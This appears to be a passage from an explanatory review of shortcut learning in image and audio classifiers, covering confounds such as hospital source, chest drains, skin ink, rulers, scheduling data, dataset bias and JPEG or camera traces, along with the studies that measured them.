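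Some of the performance that remained on the other dataset may not come from signs in the lungs. Radiographers usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but often X-ray from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. Networks could recognise this difference at new hospitals, and could also recognise a patient's sex. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still perform well on an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and an unknown part of the rest came from clues that worked in both datasets.

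### Sixty-two studies and no usable model

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to October 2020 that presented machine-learning models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. In the final version of their review, published in 2021, they started with 2,212 papers and kept 320 after reading the full texts. Of these, 62 described their methods well enough for a detailed assessment. The reviewers judged that none of the 62 presented a model of potential clinical use.

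| Finding | Studies, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| High risk of bias in at least one respect | 55 |
| Internal testing only | 48 |
| Children's X-rays as controls | 16 |
| Published code | 13 |

Thirteen studies reported external tests, but one used a test dataset that contained its training data. Small samples and missing confidence intervals were also common, so taking patients and controls from separate sources was only one of several faults. The reviewers excluded 258 papers for poor documentation, but they stress that this was not a judgement on the quality of the models. Some of these papers had appeared in leading journals, and some may describe good models.

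Later collections seem to be better in at least some respects. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If the classifier can separate patients from controls, the shortcut exists in that dataset. These tests found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection built by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A collection without these two shortcuts can still contain others, such as markers or differences in posture.

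DeGrave and colleagues found that earlier work on tuberculosis and skin lesions had also combined data sources by label. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which presents software for checking X-ray collections, still lists shortcuts as a major reason for the shortage of clinically viable models and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

### Coughs and the effect of matching

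Recruitment can create a similar problem even when all the data come from one project. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock et al., 2024) describes a dataset of recordings from 67,842 people in the United Kingdom, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on these data. But recruitment had linked symptoms to infection, so a classifier could do well by detecting general signs of illness rather than anything specific to the virus. When infected and uninfected participants were matched on recorded characteristics, including symptoms, the AUC was 0.619.

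In a hypothetical study of 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected volunteers, 80% of the infected have a cough, compared with 20% of the uninfected. Matching on symptoms pairs infected volunteers with uninfected volunteers who have the same symptom status, and leaves out anyone without a partner.

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited, with a cough | 800 | 200 |
| Recruited, without a cough | 200 | 800 |
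| Kept after matching, with a cough | 200 | 200 |
| Kept after matching, without a cough | 200 | 200 |

A model that detects only whether someone has a cough has an AUC of ½(1 + 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.80 among the recruits. In the matched group, half of the infected and half of the uninfected have a cough, so the AUC is 0.5. A model that also detects a sound specific to the virus can still rank infected people above uninfected people with the same cough status, so its AUC stays above 0.5.

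Researchers can match patients and controls only on characteristics that were recorded, and only as finely as they were recorded. If "cough" covers both mild and severe coughs, and infected participants cough harder, a classifier can still use severity to help tell the matched groups apart. Researchers also cannot match on background noise or phone type unless these were recorded. The remaining 0.119 above chance in the real study may therefore reflect a faint sound of infection, leftover differences of this kind, or both.

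A matched group also differs from the people who come for testing. Infection causes coughing, so a cough is evidence of infection, and a model that detects coughing may score higher at a test centre than in the matched group. However, Coppock and colleagues found that predictions from reported symptoms were better than those from the recordings, which leaves little reason to use the audio for screening.

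Matching could not fix the X-ray collections of 2020. It requires infected and uninfected people who share a characteristic, and no patient in these collections came from the same source as a control.

### Two sets from one institution

In a study at the University of Chicago, patients and controls came from the same institution and were labelled by RT-PCR test. A network trained on their X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on new patients from the original set, which ended in February 2021. This is well below what a network can score by recognising which source an image came from. On a second set of 5,893 patients, which ran until January 2022, its AUC fell to 0.67. The researchers had cropped every image to the area around the lungs, so markers in the corners are unlikely to have caused the drop.

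The virus, the vaccines and the patients had all changed in the meantime, so shift over time could have caused the drop. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*. Because the two sets overlapped in time, they could restrict the second to images from the period of the first, but the AUC was still only 0.66. Within the second set, the AUC was higher for images from the Delta wave of late 2021 (0.71) than for those from 2020 (0.67). Vaccination, severity, age and sex did not fully explain the difference between the sets either.

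In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) then tried changing the training. "Retrained" in the table means that they repeated the last stage of training with images from the second set instead of the first, rather than fine-tuning the finished network.

| Network | AUC, original set | AUC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.67 |
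| Retrained on the second set | – | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned on the second set | – | 0.70 |
| Average of 200 networks with resampled training data | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Retraining made performance worse, perhaps because it used only 3,771 training patients instead of 6,310. The gain from fine-tuning was too small to distinguish from chance. For the last row, the researchers drew 200 new training samples from the original training data and trained a network on each. On the original test patients, these networks scored between 0.66 and 0.73, all below the first network's 0.76. The researchers suggest that the higher score came from a lucky random split.

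Luck in the choice of training patients explains at most part of the drop, because an average gap of 0.05 remains. The new training samples were also less varied, since drawing with replacement repeats some patients and leaves out about 37% of the full training set. This could lower the scores even if the original split was not lucky. All 200 networks were tested on the same original test patients, who may have been easier to classify than those in the second set. A team with only the first set and a single split would have had no reason to doubt the 0.76.

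## Drains, ink and rulers: traces of medical care

External tests exposed shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks because the new images came from different scanners, archives and patients. Such tests are less likely to expose a shortcut that comes from medical practice, because much of that practice is the same everywhere. Doctors at most hospitals put a tube into the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung, draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before cutting it out, and X-ray a suspected broken hip ahead of routine cases. They take these steps because they already suspect the disease or have found it, and the steps leave traces in the images or their records.

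### Chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Public collections contain many X-rays that were taken after the drain was inserted but are still labelled as pneumothorax.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public copy of CheXNet, trained on the NIH radiographs. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall.

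The paper calls this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subsets, and a good average can hide poor performance on one of them. Here the network did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because a pneumothorax can kill if it isn't treated but is usually harmless once it is. Patients with a drain have also already been diagnosed, so an alarm about them is of little use.

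The formula for the hospital clue, AUC = ½(1 + a − b), also gives the score of a model that detects only drains. Here a is the share of pneumothorax images that show a drain, 0.8, and b is the share of other images that do. If b were 0.05, the model would score 0.875 without using any information about the lungs. It would score about the same at any other hospital with similar shares, so an external test there would not reveal the problem. For untreated patients, a is zero and the AUC would be 0.475, slightly worse than chance. The real network scored 0.77 on them, so it had also learned something about lungs.

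The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not measure the effect of the drain alone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains, and untreated cases may include more small pneumothoraces that are hard to see. The overall AUC of 0.87 is also lower than the two group AUCs imply. If both groups had been compared with the same negative images, it would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is too large to ignore.

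Balancing the data by drain gives more direct evidence. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the share of patients with drains also differs between the sexes. On CheXpert, this performance gap was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the drains (p > 0.1). Much of the apparent difference between the sexes was therefore probably a difference between treated and untreated patients, though a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining gap.

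In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) mention that networks can also use ECG cables to predict atelectasis, the collapse of part or all of a lung.

Recent audits of medical models have found related problems, though not all test for drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that perform well on average can fail on particular findings. Because some NIH images labelled positive were taken after treatment, the researchers reproduced their main result on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. They compared performance across findings but did not compare treated patients with untreated ones.

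Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, name drains and skin ink as known shortcuts, but their medical experiments test the patient's sex as a shortcut. Their measure of shortcut use varied with the strength of the link between sex and disease in the training data. *Slicing Through Bias* suggests some caution about such audits, because a drain effect can look like a sex effect if nobody has recorded which images show drains.

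A network may also use different shortcuts for different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) grouped test images by which regions seemed to support a shortcut and which the intended task. In collections that included CheXpert and a set of skin images, it found several groups with different error rates within a single dataset. An average over the whole dataset can hide these groups, just as the overall AUC hid the untreated patients.

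### Ink on the skin

Ink is better suited to experiments than drains are, because researchers can add it to a mole without changing the mole. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) did this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a network approved as a medical device for the European market and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified pictures of the skin).

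The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the images to remove the marks. In the table, specificity is the share of benign moles that the network did not flag. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign moles wrongly flagged, out of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
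| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| Melanomas detected, out of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The same moles were compared with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain this. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, pushing many moles over a fixed threshold. The AUC could fall further in a clinic where only some moles are marked, because a marked benign mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

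The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than remove the ink. It may also have removed hairs, other spots or anything else around the mole that caused false alarms. The rise from 17 false alarms without ink to 58 with it is therefore a fairer measure of the ink's effect than the fall from 58 to 3 after cropping.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network responded to ink because markings may have been more common on melanomas in the training images. This is plausible because doctors mark the moles that worry them, but the experiment changed only the test images, so it cannot confirm this explanation. Violet ink may also look enough like irregular pigment to raise the score even if no melanoma in the training data had been marked.

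### Rulers

A ruler beside a mole could be a similar clue if doctors measure suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. People often repeat the claim that a skin-cancer network learned to detect rulers instead of cancer. For example, Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* states that researchers discovered a network was "actually" looking for a ruler.

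The usual reference for the claim that a network relied on rulers instead of signs of skin cancer is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary on two letters to a dermatology journal. Its abstract discusses the "possible pitfalls" of automated classification tools in general, but does not mention rulers or report an experiment. A commentary can pass on a useful observation, but showing that the network did this would require much more. A network that gave higher scores to images with rulers could also be using the appearance of the mole, so researchers would have to add or remove the ruler and leave the mole unchanged.

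Winkler, Sies and Fink later ran a test of this kind by superimposing scale bars on dermoscopic images. Four scale bars each reduced the network's specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every benign mole. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. An AUC of 0.520 is close to chance, so a scale bar could disrupt the network's ranking of lesions as well as shift its scores. The share of melanomas detected did not change significantly.

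These results are good evidence that a ruler can cause false alarms, but they come from one particular network, which is not the one in the popular story. They also do not show that the network had learned to associate rulers with cancer, since an unfamiliar object might also affect its output. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that training methods designed to remove such biases notably reduced the effects of both surgical markings and rulers.

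### Hip fractures and the hospital's schedule

Some traces of care are less visible than ink or a tube. A doctor who strongly suspects a broken hip may mark the X-ray order as urgent, and the patient may then go to a different scanner than routine patients use. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied such traces in 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture.

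The researchers divided the other information into two groups. Patient details were age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. Hospital-process details included the scanner, the department, the priority of the order and the wait before the X-ray. They predicted fractures using only details the hospital already had when it took the image.

The process details alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the patient details and 0.78 for the image. Models could also predict many of the patient and process details from the image. They could identify the scanner almost perfectly, and could predict whether the order was urgent with an AUC of 0.79.

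To find out whether the image model relied on this information, the researchers kept the model the same and changed which patients it was tested on. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, they looked for a similar image without a fracture. They repeated the search, matching on more details each time.

| How the images without fractures were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
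| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient details | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process details | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

After full matching, the model did no better than chance. It had predicted fractures from the kind of patient and their route through the hospital, not from the broken bone. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed this. Matching on patient details also made fractures equally common on the two main scanners, so the drop to 0.67 is not purely an effect of those details.

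A network that can detect fractures should pass the same test. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details to match on, so this test was less demanding, but the difference in results is still striking.

The two models differed greatly in what they could learn. The Mount Sinai model had only 572 fracture images for training, and it shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels before summarising it in ten numbers. A thin fracture line might not survive that compression, so the model may have relied on the scanner and the schedule because little other information remained. The Adelaide network trained on many more fractures, and it first located the hip joint, then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

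The Adelaide network also performed worse on some groups of cases, although no artefact is needed to explain this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Passing a matched test is evidence that a model does not depend on the matched details, but the model may still perform poorly on some kinds of cases.

Scheduling clues probably transfer less well between hospitals than drains do. Among emergency department patients, 12% had a fracture in Adelaide and 4% at Mount Sinai, and the links between fracture and hospital process were stronger at Mount Sinai. An external test might therefore reveal some of a model's reliance on scheduling, but not all of it, because most hospitals put urgent cases first.

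### When a correlated clue is legitimate

These clues carry medical information. A drain is evidence that a patient has had a pneumothorax, and an urgent order is evidence that a doctor suspected something serious. Badgeley and colleagues also cite a study of hospital records by Agniel and colleagues. For 68% of the laboratory tests associated with mortality in that study, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

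Badgeley and colleagues argue that the usefulness of patient and process details depends on the model's role. A model that makes decisions on its own can benefit from these details, even if no one knows it uses them. But when a model advises a radiologist, the radiologist already knows some of them and may count them twice.

Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture and that an urgent order multiplies the odds by 4, so a patient with an urgent order has an 11% chance of a fracture. Suppose also that the model detects urgent cases from the image and correctly predicts 11%. A doctor who assumes that this prediction is based only on the bone will multiply the odds by 4 again to account for the urgent order and arrive at 33%, three times the correct probability.

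The researchers simulated this mistake by combining the image model's prediction with the patient and process details as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on everything together. The difference is small but statistically significant, and AUC does not measure how far off the probabilities were. The researchers suggest giving the model patient and process details as separate inputs, so that a doctor can tell how much of a prediction comes from the image.

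Their argument for models that work alone needs a limit, because a drain can mislead a model even when no doctor is involved. Software that sorts new X-rays so that radiologists read the most urgent first will put treated patients ahead of untreated ones if it relies on drains. A drain appears only after someone has made the diagnosis that the software is supposed to speed up, whereas an urgent order exists before anyone takes the X-ray, so the software could reasonably use the order.

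The formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* covers the drain but not the urgent order. If the software is for untreated patients, none of them has a drain, so the drain adds no information once the software is in use. The urgent order remains informative then, but it can mislead a doctor who already knows about it.

The test therefore has to suit the model's use. A pneumothorax detector meant for new patients should be tested separately on untreated patients. A model that advises a doctor should be judged by how much it adds to what the doctor already knows. At Mount Sinai, adding the image to the process details did not improve the AUC. Adding it to the patient and process details together raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which is surprising for a model that scored 0.52 on fully matched patients. Perhaps the hospital's records were incomplete, and the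 image supplied some of the missing details about the patient and the scanner.

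## Web photographs: recognisable datasets and invisible camera traces

General image collections contain millions of web photographs taken with all kinds of cameras. Despite this variety, a network can classify photographs by the collection they came from, and its features retain traces of how each photograph was taken and saved.

### Name that dataset

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of several collections an image came from, an experiment they called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024) recount in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* that the classifier was highly accurate and that models trained on one collection did poorly on others. Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections, and Liu and He repeated the experiment to see whether this had solved the problem.

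They used six collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, from the wider web; WIT, from Wikipedia; ImageNet, from search engines; and DataComp and LAION, both from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They trained their network on a million images from each collection and tested it on another 10,000 from each.

| Collections | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
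| YFCC, CC, ImageNet (highest of all sets of three) | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| CC, DataComp, LAION (lowest of all sets of three) | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| All six | 69.2% | 16.7% |

Of the 20 possible sets of three, 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The other four are the sets that include both DataComp and LAION, and their accuracies range from 63% to 72%. A network that always recognised the third collection but guessed between these two would score 67%. Two collections with the same origin are evidently much harder to tell apart.

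Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the task on YFCC, CC and DataComp. They could look through the labelled training images for as long as they liked, but averaged only 45.4%.

The network did not succeed by memorising images. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. Such samples have no systematic differences, so the network could only memorise which sample each image came from. Without augmentation, it did so perfectly with 10,000 images per sample but failed with 100,000, and it never did better than chance on new images. With the real collections, training on more images improved accuracy on new images, from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million.

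It is less certain what the network recognises. Liu and He trained new networks on images they had blurred, shrunk or added noise to. These changes should disrupt fine traces, such as those left by file compression, yet accuracy was still 68.4% on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Networks can therefore identify the datasets without fine traces, but the original network, which was trained on sharp images, may still have used them.

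Much of the difference is in what the pictures show. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) finds that YFCC has many pictures of outdoor scenes and of people together, probably because Flickr users post such pictures, while CC and DataComp contain more advertisements and other graphics. DataComp has the fewest different objects per image, possibly because its developers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which usually show a single object.

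A recognisable collection, like a recognisable hospital, offers a model a shortcut only if it also predicts the label, and a model trained on a single collection has no differences between collections to use. The more general risk is that each collection covers only some of the kinds of image a model will be used on. Liu and He pretrained a network on each of the six collections without labels and measured its training objective on all of them. On each collection, the network pretrained on it did best, but a network pretrained on the same total number of images from all six did best on average. These scores do not show how many more objects a classifier would get wrong.

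### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

If collections differ because people gathered them differently, repeating the same procedure should produce the same kind of images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried this with the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new candidate images from Flickr, restricted to a similar period, and chose among them using the original instructions.

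Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. They also judged some of the original test images. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the object is to recognise. For each class, the researchers then drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

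Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Developers had been comparing models on the old test for years, but overfitting to its particular images is an unlikely explanation for the drop. It should have affected the newest models most, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

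Recht and colleagues also drew two easier test sets from the same candidates. They checked all three sets by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

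The choice of images alone moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks tested. The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched images should have been about equally easy, or slightly easier.

### The same votes, but harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. If most of the candidate images are hard to recognise, many of the high scores will be due to chance.

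Suppose that each worker selects a clear image with a probability of 90% and an unclear one with a probability of 60%. Suppose also that 75% of images in the original test set are clear, because they have already been through a selection, compared with 25% of the new candidates. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers select an image is 19.4% if it is clear and 12.1% if it is unclear. By Bayes' rule, eight selections out of ten therefore multiply the odds that an image is clear by 1.6. For an image from the original set, the odds rise from 3 to 4.8, a probability of 83%. For a new candidate, they rise from ⅓ to 0.53, a probability of 35%.

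Matching these two images by their votes usually replaces a clear image with an unclear one. The last column of the table shows the result of matching at every number of votes. The model in the bottom row is right on 90% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones.

| | Original test set | New candidates | Rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| True selection frequency | 82.5% | 67.5% | 76% |
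| Model's accuracy | 80% | 60% | 72% |

Accuracy drops by eight points even though the model performs as well as before on each kind of image. The votes used for matching agree by design, so detecting the problem requires collecting new votes.

Engstrom and colleagues did so with 40 workers per image. The selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set, so the rebuilt set, which had seemed to lead by two points, actually trailed by more than four. They had screened their workers more strictly, which may be why both figures were higher than before. But the votes from 2019 showed the same problem. When the researchers matched images using five of each image's votes, those five overestimated the selection frequency by two to three points compared with the remaining votes. Matching with five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

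More workers reduce the error but do not eliminate it. In a simplified model from the same paper, the rebuilt set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered candidates, and with n workers the candidates' share is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If both are 2, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

Reweighting the rebuilt set by the new votes to correct for this reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, and two statistical corrections for the remaining noise gave estimates of 4.6 and 3.6 points. The 3.6-point estimate (±1.5) depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, though it held up when the researchers varied them. Part of the remaining gap may also come from selection, because the original images have now satisfied two groups of workers,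 years apart and perhaps with different standards, while the new images have satisfied only one.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Recht and colleagues had already concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and the reply explains how a careful procedure could have made them harder. Both test sets consist of photographs that enough workers recognised. An image's chance of selection, P(s = 1 | x, y), therefore depends on how easy it is to recognise, so neither score estimates accuracy on web photographs in general.

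### Traces of the camera and the file

People can easily see that a picture is an advertisement or that its subject is unclear, but other traces of how it was collected are nearly invisible. JPEG compression, for example, shrinks files by discarding detail that people barely notice, and a quality setting determines how much it discards.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other models to use. They re-saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings and trained classifiers to identify the setting from the features. They did the same with three degrees of sharpening and three sizes. With the best vision-language models, such as versions of CLIP, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate on all three tasks, compared with 17% to 33% by chance.

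Testing for traces of the camera is harder, because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings. They covered the central 95% of each image, which left too little for an encoder to recognise the subject, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test data. The probes still identified the manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time with every vision-language model, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% by chance.

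These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection by picking the picture with the most similar features. One model almost always succeeded when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the partner, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the first picture. The features of two different scenes taken with the same type of camera could be more similar than those of one scene taken with both types.

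Ramos and colleagues did a similar test with compression, labelling each test image by the classes of the training images with the most similar features. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably when only training images of the right class, or only those of the wrong classes, shared the test image's JPEG setting. The compression traces did the most harm in the second case. When the settings were random, accuracy was typically just below its level with identical settings throughout.

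### Compression as a clue to the class

Why would an encoder retain something so irrelevant? Stojnić and colleagues suggest that compression and camera settings help to predict the labels or captions in the training data. To measure the link, they used Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (N (k − 1)) )

Here N is the number of images, and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. χ² is the sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over every combination of class and setting, where the expected count is what the count would be if class and setting were independent. V is 0 if there is no link and 1 if the class determines the setting. For camera and species in the two-camera example, V is 0.8.

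V between JPEG setting and class was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Both associations are very weak and partly due to chance. If setting and class were independent, V would still be about 0.03 for 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and somewhat higher for ImageNet-21k, which has fewer images per class. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to the traces, as the hypothesis predicts, but they had also trained on more images and classes.

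The experiment in which each class had its own JPEG setting is much better evidence. The 22 settings combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and V was roughly equal to the probability that an image received its class's setting. When that probability was 80%, the link between setting and class was therefore about as strong as the link between camera and species in the two-camera example.

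Strengthening the link between compression and the classes made accuracy depend on compression. It also made probes better at identifying compression, as well as resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, which nobody had tied to the classes. The network had apparently learned to rely on fine pixel detail in general. In an ordinary network, information about compression was strong in the early layers and faded in the later ones, but in a network trained with a strong link it kept growing.

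When the settings were random, probes could barely identify them, and did worse than they did on a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak natural link matters. But random re-saving also means that the training data includes every class at every level of compression, which could itself train the network to ignore compression.

Links with camera settings may be stronger. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of part of LAION, come with camera records. Sorting their captions into 6,238 topics showed, for instance, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photographers at a match stand far from the players, so this link is not just an accident of collection. A model that relied on this link could still fail on a match photographed with a phone from the touchline.

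To vary the link, they made three subsets of 6.4 million images each and trained networks on them in the same way as CLIP. They counted each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed (the sensor's sensitivity to light) as one camera setting.

| Subset | How they selected the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker link | Every topic cut to the size of the rarest one for that setting | 0.166 |
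| Natural link | At random | 0.255 |
| Stronger link | Only the 40 most common topics for each setting | 0.396 |

The type of camera interfered most with recognition after training on the subset with the stronger link, and usually least after training on the one with the weaker link. Accuracy on ImageNet classes was lowest with the stronger link and highest with the weaker one. The subsets differ in their photographs as well as in the strength of the link, although the same topics were generally common in all three. Probes for camera settings gave less conclusive results.

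### Reducing the sensitivity

Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, were among the least sensitive to processing and camera traces in the 2025 study. Many train on heavily altered copies of each image. To test whether this was why, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP model with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. These augmentations greatly reduced the processing traces the model retained, but reduced camera traces less consistently. They cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, trains without them and still retains relatively little information about compression.

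Stojnić and colleagues added the same three augmentations while training an ordinary classifier on the unmodified ImageNet. Blurring alone made the classifier less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera. Using all three augmentations together reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

They also developed a correction for models that are already trained, which adds one linear layer after the encoder. First, a probe is trained to predict an image's JPEG setting from the layer's output. Then the layer is trained to make the probe's predictions as uncertain as possible, while staying close to the original features and pushing apart the features of images with the same setting. The two steps alternate ten times.

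Similar adversarial training did not help with the camera traps, where removing information about the camera could also remove information about the species. The JPEG correction avoids this problem because the researchers assign the settings at random, independently of the class.

The table compares the two methods on the same type of network. "Interference" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between tests where the trace favours the right answer and tests where it favours wrong ones.

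| | Neither | Augmentations | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for JPEG setting (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe for manufacturer (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Interference from JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Interference from camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet classes | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

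The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, yet it also reduced the effects of resizing and the camera. Using both methods lowered this network's ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points, a large loss where interference was already small. On larger pretrained models, the layer left accuracy unchanged or slightly improved it.

The augmentations also raised accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions. These gains may have little to do with camera traces, because a network trained on grey and blurred pictures also learns to depend less on colour and texture. The added layer often improved accuracy on these images too, mostly in the encoders that had been most sensitive, but it sometimes lowered it in less sensitive ones.

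### Detectors of generated images

Sensitivity to fine pixel detail helps a network tell AI-generated images from photographs. In another test by Stojnić and colleagues, networks trained with a strong link between compression and class did this better than an ordinary network. But the same sensitivity lets a detector learn how its training images were saved instead of how they were made.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed six datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, a format that loses no detail, while all or most of the real photographs had been through JPEG compression. The generated images also came in a few fixed sizes, while the photographs usually came in many. As in the COVID-19 collections, a model could separate the two classes almost perfectly by recognising how the files had been processed.

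To test whether detectors relied on JPEG traces, the researchers used GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with the output of eight generators. Compressing the generated images, even at a high quality setting, made detectors mistake many of them for photographs. But compression may have done this by erasing the traces a generator leaves, so the researchers also tested real portraits that had never been compressed, which contain no generator traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of these portraits as real. It recognised 94.8% after light compression and all of them after heavy compression, so it had treated JPEG traces as a sign of authenticity.

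Detectors also made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. One trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN did well on most photographs, but not on very small ones.

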